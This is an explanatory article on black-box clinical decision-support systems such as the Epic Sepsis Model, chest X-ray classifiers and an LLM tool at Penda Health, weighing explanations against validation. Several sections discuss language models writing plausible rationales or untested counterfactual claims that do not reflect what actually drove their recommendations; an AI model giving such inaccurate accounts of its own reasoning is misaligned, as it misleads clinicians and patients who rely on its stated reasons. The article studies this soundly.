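# Black-box clinical AI recommendations and whether a model's explanation of itself can be trusted

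## What is a black-box clinical recommendation, and what would count as explaining it?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a recommendation about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. Early programs applied rules that people had written. Many newer ones are machine-learning models. A computer fits a mathematical function to many past cases, and the function then turns a new patient's data into a score, a label or a paragraph of advice. Such a model is a black box when its user cannot see how it gets from input to output, either because the function is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

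Doctors, patients and regulators often want reasons along with the advice, and developers supply them in several ways. A language model that gives the advice can also write the reasons. It is an open question whether such reasons are any evidence that the advice is right, and many doctors now have cause to ask. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports a 2026 survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% covers every use of AI, so it is an upper limit on the share who take clinical advice from it.

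### Three kinds of system

The Epic Sepsis Model is a risk score that the health-records company Epic Systems builds into its software. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and prompt treatment lowers the death rate. The second version of the model uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables in the patient's record (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Every 15 minutes it produces a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses the threshold above which an alert appears, so the same score can mean different things in different places. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared four US health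 systems, each with a locally tuned copy, and found that the threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one to 37 at another. Some hospitals simplify the output further. At Ochsner, a US health system, the model sorted patients into four risk categories, and only the top two triggered an interrupting alert (*Alert to Action*, 2023).

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial image classifier, takes in a frontal chest X-ray and returns a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. It also returns a heat map showing where each finding lies. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developer trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults and that the software calls a finding positive at a score of 15 or above. Clinicians may see less than the model computes. hChestXR, the product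 tested in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, shows coloured overlays only for positive findings, so a clinician can't tell from them whether a negative finding scored just below the cut-off or near zero. Even the researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below.

A language model takes in text and produces text. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi that runs in the background while a clinician fills in the record of a visit. When the clinician leaves a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to a general-purpose language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time), together with a summary of local guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour,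 a rationale for it and an action to consider. Green shows as a tick, and yellow shows as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Other products answer questions at the bedside, including OpenEvidence, ChatGPT for Clinicians and a chatbot version of the reference work UpToDate, according to the Miami Herald.

Of the three, only the language model gives reasons with its advice, and it does so whether or not the advice is good. In a randomised trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or wholly unsafe or inappropriate. The tool is instructed to give a rationale every time, so those 42 presumably had one too.

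### Secrecy and complexity

A black box can be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, or one that its owner will not disclose. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this distinction, and the two versions of the Epic model are black boxes of different kinds. Epic's models are proprietary, and Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer* points out that companies selling medical software have intellectual property to protect. Version 1, from 2018, was nevertheless a simple model, a penalised logistic regression that multiplies each item in the record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. Anyone with the list of weights could look up what each item contributes.

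That would have been useful to know, because antibiotics were among the predictors. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises with the order partly reflects their own suspicion. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely causes of version 1's poor results in outside tests. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says the Epic model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". It adds that the model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when the count excluded anything after the order for a blood culture.

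Version 2, from 2022, is both secret and complex. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. One blood result can appear in many branches, raising the score in some and lowering it in others, depending on the patient's other values. Even if Epic published every branch, a doctor on a ward would still be unable to say why this patient scored 38. By Epic's own count, reported by Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025.

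Neural networks, the models behind image classifiers and language models, are even harder to read. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues built a chest X-ray model for an experiment with doctors, reported in *Fool Me Once?* (2024). Its first stage divides the film into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each cell with 1,024 numbers, for a total of 50,176. The later stages work from those numbers, none of which has a label such as "fluid" or "rib". Publishing the weights (the fixed numbers inside a network that determine what it computes) is useful because outsiders can then run the model, alter its inputs and measure what changes, but they still can't read its calculation.

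### Where explanations come from

Some systems give no reasons for their recommendations. Copenhagen's emergency line used a model that listened to calls and raised an alert when the conversation suggested cardiac arrest. The alert did not show which part of the call had triggered it or how confident the model was. In a randomised trial, dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew the model had done well in tests. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the lack of reasons may be part of the cause, along with a high number of false alarms.

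Explanations, where a system has them, come from three sources:

- A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after the model has computed its output. The heat map over an X-ray is the usual example in imaging (a saliency map, in the field's terms). For a risk score it is more often a feature attribution, a set of numbers dividing the score among the patient's data.
- An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form that its own calculation can serve as the explanation. A short decision tree qualifies, and so does a regression with few terms. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that advised on antibiotics, could answer the question "why?" by tracing back through its own calculations.
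- A self-explanation is an account written by the model that made the recommendation. AI Consult's rationale for a red alert is one.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation always loses some of the model's calculation, because an explanation that matched it completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Interpretable models avoid this gap in principle, though Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that has to be tested. Self-explanations are the least constrained, since a language model produces its rationale the way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the rationale matches the computation behind the advice.

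### Convincing, true and faithful

An explanation can be good in three ways. Plausibility is how convincing it is to the reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who found that researchers often conflated the two. Kayser and colleagues add explanation correctness, which is whether the medical statements in the explanation are true, regardless of what produced the output. They measured it by having three radiologists rate each explanation on a seven-point scale.

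An invented patient shows how these can differ. A 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. She has a temperature of 38.6 °C, a raised white-cell count and, on her chest X-ray, a white patch at the base of the right lung. Her record also shows that an out-of-hours doctor ordered antibiotics the evening before. A language model receives the notes and the X-ray and recommends treating her for pneumonia, which she does have.

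Suppose a model recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia and explains that the patch on the chest X-ray, the fever and the white cell count point to a bacterial lung infection. Every statement in the explanation is true, and most doctors would accept the argument. Someone then deletes the line about antibiotics from the input and runs the model again, and the recommendation changes to heart failure. When they restore that line and remove the X-ray, fever and blood count instead, the model recommends pneumonia again. Removing part of the input to see whether the answer changes is called ablation. Here it shows that the antibiotic order drove the recommendation. The explanation was unfaithful because it left out the order, even though what it said was correct and plausible.

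Suppose the text had instead cited yesterday's antibiotic order as the main basis for the recommendation. That would be a very weak argument for pneumonia, and a doctor would probably think less of the tool for it. But it would be more useful to know, because the doctor could see that the recommendation repeats a colleague's suspicion and should not count as a second opinion. The doctor could then go back to the film and judge it directly.

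The table adds two cases. The first is the same woman with a false explanation, and the second is a man who is breathless from heart failure and whose own doctor had started antibiotics as a precaution. The model recommends treatment for pneumonia each time.

| Patient | Explanation on screen | Are its statements true? | What drove the output | Likely effect on the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with pneumonia | Patch, fever, white cells | Yes | Patch, fever, white cells | Accepts right advice for the right reason |
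| Woman with pneumonia | Patch, fever, white cells | Yes | Antibiotic order | Accepts right advice and trusts the model too much |
| Woman with pneumonia | Antibiotic order | Yes, but no ground for the diagnosis | Antibiotic order | Discounts the advice and looks at the film |
| Woman with pneumonia | Collapsed left lung | No | Patch, fever, white cells | May reject right advice |
| Man with heart failure | Hazy lung bases, breathlessness | Yes | Antibiotic order | May accept wrong advice |

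Kayser and colleagues gave doctors and medical students cases that resemble both the false explanation and the heart-failure patient. In one case, a model correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid in the airways) but gave explanations that radiologists had rated poorly, and participants did worse than with no explanation. In another, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung, but radiologists had rated its explanations highly, and participants tended to accept the mistake. The radiologists rated only whether the explanations were medically correct, not whether they described what produced the model's output.

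For the woman with pneumonia, the text about the patch, the fever and the white cells would be the same whether those findings or the antibiotic order drove the answer, so a reader cannot tell from the text which did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Users making better decisions with explanations than without does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would quickly make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would bear no relation to how it reached its answers.

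### Why the model answered, and why the answer is right

People often use the word "explanation" for answers to two different questions. The first is why the model output "pneumonia". The answer is a claim about what caused the model's output, which in the example was the antibiotic order, and we can test it by changing an input and running the model again. The second is why pneumonia is the right diagnosis. The answer is a medical justification that makes claims about the patient and about disease, and clinicians can test it by examining her, looking at the film, sending a sample to the laboratory and checking the guidelines. Rudin describes this as the difference between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works.

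Evidence about how a model behaves is weak evidence about the effects of treatment. If deleting the antibiotic order lowers a model's sepsis score, that doesn't mean withholding antibiotics would lower the patient's risk of sepsis. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but accept that these methods unpack a model's behaviour and are not in general a source of evidence about the effects of treatment. They also note that some explanations of behaviour tell a doctor more than others. If a method singles out a patient's glucose level, the doctor understands what that means and can judge whether it makes sense. If it highlights a region of an X-ray, the doctor may see a kidney or a patch of pneumonia there but cannot know that the model responded to the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues show the case of a ten-year-old with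 a history of bone cancer in the first right rib. The software highlighted the correct spot with a score of 73, but classified it as three kinds of lung abnormality because those were the nearest labels it had.

A medical justification is worth having even when it is unfaithful. The doctor treating the woman can look at the base of the right lung, see the patch and treat her based on it, whatever the model computed. But the doctor can't carry that confidence over to the man with heart failure, or to any case where the statements are too many or too specialised to check. In those cases the doctor is relying on the model rather than the argument, and what matters is whether the stated reasons are the ones that drive its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the reader takes it for the model's actual reasoning and has a serious decision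 to make. They don't think perfect faithfulness is attainable, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kinds of input.

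## Why should a clinical recommendation come with its reasons?

People differ in why they want clinical AI to give reasons. Some hope to catch the model's mistakes. Others think that a doctor can't answer for unexplained advice, that a patient can't properly agree to it, or that nobody can tell when a patient is unlike the ones the model learned from. Some of these arguments require an explanation faithful to what the model computed, while others require only a sound medical justification. Researchers disagree about whether any of them succeeds. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers from a six-year span and found neither a consensus nor a trend.

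### Reasons expose errors

A model can learn a pattern that is real in its training data but dangerous to act on. Testing it on more data of the same kind won't reveal the danger, because that data contains the pattern too. Someone who can see what the model relies on may notice the danger. So a clinical model should show what it relies on before anyone uses it on patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, a US project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Researchers trained several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than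 one who survived, and guessing would score 0.5. On another dataset, of 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

The project was also testing a program that learned if-then rules, such as "if the systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk" (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). The rules were less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read them. One rule the program produced was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) remarked in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that even someone with no medical training could see that this was odd.

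The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home might have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

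The team reasoned that if the rule program had found the pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too, and they decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could fix that by changing one weight.

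Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up the risk from a separate curve for each item in the record, plus a few terms for pairs of items. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care.

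Nobody ever had an explanation of the neural networks in this case, though people often cite it to show that a model must explain itself. The team found the asthma rule in a different model and inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern. A table of death rates with and without asthma would presumably have shown that pattern too, and a knowledgeable reader needed only the pattern to spot the fault. Once the team suspected asthma, they could also have tested a network directly by ablation. The choice of data also gave some warning. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that the database held only hospital patients, so any model trained on it assumes that people who do well in hospital would do equally well at home.

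But the rule program produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody thought to check it, and Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned that pattern too. To find a fault that nobody suspects, people need a faithful account of what the particular model relies on. An account that omitted chest pain would not have helped, and neither would a medical justification. For example, a language model might recommend sending a 30-year-old with asthma home and cite her age, blood pressure and oxygen level. Those reasons could all be true and sensible even if the asthma entry was the deciding factor.

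One objection is that a proper test on patients would find such faults without any explanation. The project's researchers planned to evaluate their rule-based model on patients treated at home as well as in hospital. That would have been a better test, but if doctors were already admitting most people with asthma, the home-treated group would have included few of them. Another objection, which Caruana accepts, is that seeing a pattern doesn't tell anyone whether it is an error. An insurer forecasting deaths and costs should keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast more accurate, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. The reader therefore has to know what the model is for and how doctors treated the patients in the data, and an explanation of the model includes neither fact.

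### The clinician answers for the decision

One argument for giving reasons is that a doctor who follows a recommendation is responsible for what happens to the patient. It is unreasonable to hold people responsible for a decision they had no means of assessing, and nobody can assess a recommendation that comes without reasons. Either the recommendation must come with its reasons, or whoever built or bought the system must take some of the responsibility.

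Mansi and Riedl (2025) write in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that physicians both are and feel ethically, professionally and legally responsible for outcomes, and so act as a buffer between patients and harmful AI output. Responsibility may be less clear-cut in practice. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the interviewees largely left trust and accountability to institutions. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

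The main objection to requiring reasons is that doctors already take responsibility for treatments nobody can fully explain. Defenders of black-box models, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, point to paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants. Doctors prescribe these drugs responsibly because trials have shown that they work, even though how they work is partly or wholly unclear. An opponent in the same review replies that the comparison fails for lithium, because a doctor who doesn't know how lithium works still knows which facts about the patient led to the prescription. A doctor given a black-box recommendation doesn't know which facts produced it.

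Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with the defenders. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but they think many versions of the argument wrongly assume that a doctor who uses an AI tool uses nothing else. Doctors normally also have the patient's history, the examination and other tests. In a case like that of the woman with pneumonia, a medical justification that the doctor can check is enough, whether or not the model used it.

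The reply is stronger when the doctor has nothing to check yet. Some hospital systems predict a patient's deterioration several hours in advance, when the patient may still look well. The doctor then has to decide how much weight to give the alert, and true statements about the patient won't settle that. The doctor needs to know what drove the alert or how often such alerts are right. So under the responsibility argument, a recommendation needs a sound justification when the doctor can verify the decision, and either a faithful explanation or a good track record when the doctor can't.

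Showing a model's reasons can also make it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. Ankolekar (2026) points out that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may give the patient an explanation that reflects the AI's conclusion rather than an independent assessment. A written rationale probably makes this easier, because the clinician can repeat it word for word.

### The patient has to agree to it

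Consent is valid only if the patient has the information relevant to the choice, including the reasons for the recommendation. If nobody knows why a model made a recommendation, nobody can give the patient those reasons. On this view, doctors should not rely on black-box advice when they ask for consent.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that patients should know when AI has taken a meaningful part in a diagnosis, just as the law already treats it as relevant that a trainee took part or an outside practice read the scan. It explicitly does not demand technical explainability. Ordinary medicine gives this position some support. Blackman and Veerapen compare black-box advice with idiopathic disease, where the cause is unknown, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out alternatives. Patients agree to treatment in such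 cases every day. They need to know the likely benefits and harms, their other options, and how sure the doctor is. A sound medical justification covers most of that, and a faithful account of the model's calculation would add little.

Patients also have to weigh a recommendation against their own values. Suppose a system ranks treatments for an elderly man with advanced cancer and puts chemotherapy first because it offers the longest expected survival. He would rather have fewer months at home with a clear head, but to say so he has to know that the ranking is based on survival. A developer can state the system's goal once for every patient, but the statement has to be true. A general-purpose language model may have no fixed ranking to look up. If it writes that an option offers "the best quality of life", nobody can check that phrase against a documented goal.

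To contest a recommendation, people need a faithful explanation, one that gives the model's actual reasons. Suppose a woman's record wrongly lists dementia, and a model recommends against surgery because of that entry. If the explanation mentions dementia, her family can have the record corrected and ask for a new recommendation. But if it mentions only her age and frailty, which are both real, they will find nothing to correct.

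The most useful explanation would be a counterfactual one, which states how the output would have changed if the input had been different. For example, the model would have recommended surgery if the dementia entry had been absent. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by removing the entry and running the model again. Amann and colleagues note that people find counterfactual explanations easy to understand because they often explain things the same way themselves, but that meaningful ones can be difficult to find and take a lot of computation. For example, it would not help her family to know that the model would have recommended surgery for a woman of 40.

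Patients may not be able to use the reasons they are given. Between 22% and 58% of people in EU countries report difficulty finding or understanding health information, according to Ankolekar. This weakens the argument from consent, which depends on the patient understanding the reasons. It affects the argument from contestability less, because a relative, another doctor or a lawyer can read the reasons on the patient's behalf.

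### This patient may be unlike the others

A clinical recommendation should come with the facts behind it, because a model's accuracy is an average over many patients and a doctor has to treat a particular one. A doctor who can see those facts may notice that one of them means something different in this patient.

A man with a low deterioration score and a normal pulse may be taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and can hide the fast pulse of a serious infection. If the explanation lists his normal pulse as a reason for the low score, his doctor knows to discount that reason. This helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the pulse did lower the score. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, predicted risk was lower when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea (a test of kidney function), probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who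 look healthy. If something similar lowered the man's score, an explanation that cited his pulse would direct the doctor to the wrong item, even though his pulse is in fact normal.

Blackman and Veerapen object that doctors can compare their patient with the people in the training data. The developer would have to publish who those people were, but wouldn't have to explain individual outputs. The chest X-ray software described earlier was trained on adults, so anyone who knew that had reason to be cautious about using it for a ten-year-old. Some mismatches between training and use have nothing to do with the patient. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen review describes a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable.

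This is a good objection for age, sex and ethnicity, but other differences are harder to spot from a description of the training data. In the pneumonia study, about 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the database had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. A hospital that entered a pulse of 78 would have given the model a value unlike any in its training data. A table of the patients' ages and sexes would not have revealed this problem. The researchers found it because they could see the odd shape of the model's curve for heart rate. Once such a problem is found, the developer can fix it for every patient, so the faithful account may be more useful to the people who test the model than to the doctor at the bedside.

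### What clinicians and patients ask for

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. This result doesn't show whether they want to know how the model works or why the diagnosis is right.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants saw a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind each alert. For each of two patients, they saw lists from two different explanation methods, and the lists disagreed. For one patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the other list didn't include it.

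The conflicting reasons did not much bother the participants, provided that the alert was accurate. An alert would prompt them to examine the patient and form their own view. For six of them, accurate predictions mattered more for trust than accurate explanations. Twelve trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth". That preference reflects how plausible the list seemed, and is little evidence of whether it was faithful to the model. Every alert in the exercise was correct, so we can't tell from the interviews how the same people would treat conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

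They wanted explanations mainly for complicated cases and for junior staff, and seven asked for them to be simple, concise and optional. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new and less once its users have seen it perform well. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, described opening the explanation only when the model's risk rating differed from their own. A clinician in that position is deciding whether to defer to the model, so a persuasive but unfaithful explanation is especially risky.

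In studies comparing types of explanation, clinicians often favour medical ones. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested 63 surgeons and physicians on advice about ordering blood products before an operation. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with scores from SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method. Mingels and Penders likewise found that clinicians cared more about guidance they could act on than about technical transparency. Some clinicians do ask about the model itself, and in the interviews for *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, one wanted to know why a cutoff was 15 and not 20.

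People's stated priorities may differ from what influences their trust. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in 16 invented scenarios. Explainability had a large effect on their ratings (coefficient 0.63), while the system's stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). Interviewees in the Australian study, by contrast, put accuracy first, although the two studies used different methods and tasks. If the Spanish result holds in real clinics, developers could gain more trust by adding an explanation than by making the model more accurate, even if the explanation were unfaithful.

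Patients seem to care a lot about who is in charge. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that a Gallup poll found patients more open to AI decisions than their providers assume, but that their comfort depended on human oversight. In the experiments described in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people trusted a physician's decision less when AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only supplied analyses or images. They also thought the physician had been less considerate of their particular circumstances, which is close to the worry about whether a recommendation fits the individual patient.

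Patients and doctors may also want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Counterfactual explanations would help a patient contest a decision if they are true, but a language model can write "without the dementia entry I would have recommended surgery" even if no one has tested that claim.

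## Could proof that a system works take the place of reasons?

A hospital can find out whether a recommendation system works without knowing how it works. It can run the system on patients whose data wasn't used to train it, count how often it is right, and then test whether patients do better when doctors use it. Several writers on medical AI argue that this process, called validation, is a better basis for trust than any explanation, and that people who ask machines for reasons hold them to a standard that doctors don't meet.

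### Medicine already uses treatments it can't explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, and Blackman and Veerapen describe London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. Like other defenders of black boxes, London compares them to drugs, and adds that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

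London also argues that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died. The mastectomy case is relevant to the reasons a language model writes because the surgeons' theory was a medical justification that convinced experts but was wrong.

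On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will harm some patients for no proven benefit. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. London would have regulators approve a black-box model only for named uses, as they do a drug, and only after trials against standard care. In the pneumonia project, the models predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but nobody had shown that they could predict who would be safe at home. London takes that as a reason to validate a model for the exact decision it will inform.

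Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison between black-box AI and drugs. They point out that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because the operator has to know how the machine can fail. They also think doctors should try to understand why treatments work, even where they have managed without knowing.

### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why a good record justifies belief, which they call computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary black box, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor who knows that dose-AI is reliable can justifiably believe its next dose is right without being able to follow the calculation.

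A run of correct answers is not enough, because an unreliable process can produce one by luck. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects something real or only a simplification in the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
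- the judgement of experts in the field

They also argue against explaining one algorithm with another. Suppose a program draws a heat map to show how a skin-cancer classifier reached its answer. The doctor can't follow the program's calculation any better than the classifier's, so the claim that the map shows the classifier's workings needs its own justification. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem.

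That argument is a sound objection to taking a heat map at face value, but reliabilism also suggests an answer to it. If a good record can justify belief in a recommended dose, it can also justify belief in an explanation, once someone has tested the explanation method and found it usually right. Ablation largely avoids the problem because it reruns the original model and needs no second one. Durán and Jongsma bring transparency back as a further sign of reliability. At one point they call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that reliabilism's merits as an alternative to transparency were among their critics' main concerns.

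They are clear that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. An algorithm may correctly detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would be putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between believing and acting in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

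### "Ersatz understanding" and "false hope"

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc explanations can do harm. The usual method fits a simple function to the black box's outputs, not to the original patient data, and often only for cases close to the one in question. The reasons it gives may therefore differ from those behind the output. Users feel better informed without being so, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and that a misleading explanation can misdirect people investigating a mistake.

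They would rather regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. This is close to ablation, and it would show a doctor something true about the model without a written explanation.

In the same year Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods in health care a "false hope". According to Cinà and colleagues' summary, the three argue that explanations can help people who study a model over many cases, but not a doctor deciding about one patient. The doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition.

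Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. When a model uses health records, a doctor may notice that it treated a worrying blood result as harmless and decide not to follow its recommendation. Reporting such oddities could also expose a fault that affects many patients. This is a fair point about readability, but it assumes the explanation is faithful.

Both critiques concern explanations produced by a separate method, and researchers can at least measure how closely such an explanation fits the black box's behaviour. The worry about ersatz understanding seems stronger for a language model's written rationale, because nobody has fitted the rationale to the model's behaviour.

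### Do doctors meet the standard?

Durán and Jongsma question whether AI should have to be more transparent than the people it advises. Patients and colleagues generally accept a doctor's account of a decision after the event, though nobody can inspect the thinking behind it. London makes a similar point about clinical judgement, which draws on associations that other people often cannot access.

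Psychologists have evidence that such accounts can be wrong. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a classic study that Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson published in 1977. In what looked like a consumer survey, some people chose among four different nightgowns, and others among four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Position strongly influenced their choices, and people tended to prefer the item furthest to their right. When the researchers asked for reasons, no one mentioned position. The participants gave other reasons sincerely, because they didn't know what had influenced them.

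A doctor's explanation could go wrong in the same way, but the study is limited evidence about doctors. Its participants had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, whereas a patient's symptoms usually give a doctor several good reasons for a decision. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* also points out that Nisbett and Wilson thought people often err about why they did something but know a good deal about what they are attending to and feeling. So a doctor may be wrong about what led to a decision and still report accurately that the patient's breathing looked laboured.

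If doctors were as unreliable as the shoppers, that would be a reason to doubt both their accounts of themselves and a machine's. Trust in doctors depends more on examinations, supervised training and reviews of results than on their introspection. These checks are the human counterpart of validation, and to that extent the comparison supports London.

But a colleague can challenge a doctor's stated reasons, for example by asking why they didn't apply to yesterday's patient. A supervisor can correct a mistaken belief and expect the doctor to act differently next time. A doctor who is liable for a bad decision has a motive to look for errors before acting. These practices can improve care even when the doctor has misreported what caused the decision. They don't carry over to a model just because it produces similar sentences. Nobody can discipline or sue the model, and correcting it in one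 conversation doesn't ensure it will treat the next patient differently. Its developer, the hospital and the doctor who used it can be held to account instead.

Anyone with access to a model can experiment on it, which gives models one advantage over doctors. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of position from a pattern across many shoppers, but a researcher can give a model the same patient record a thousand times, changing one item each time. It is therefore reasonable to ask for better evidence about what drives a model's recommendations than anyone could get about a doctor's. Better evidence also matters because a fault in a widely sold model can affect patients at hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients.

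### What happened with the Epic Sepsis Model

Validation can take the place of reasons only if someone does it before the system is in wide use. Epic developed and validated version 1 of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

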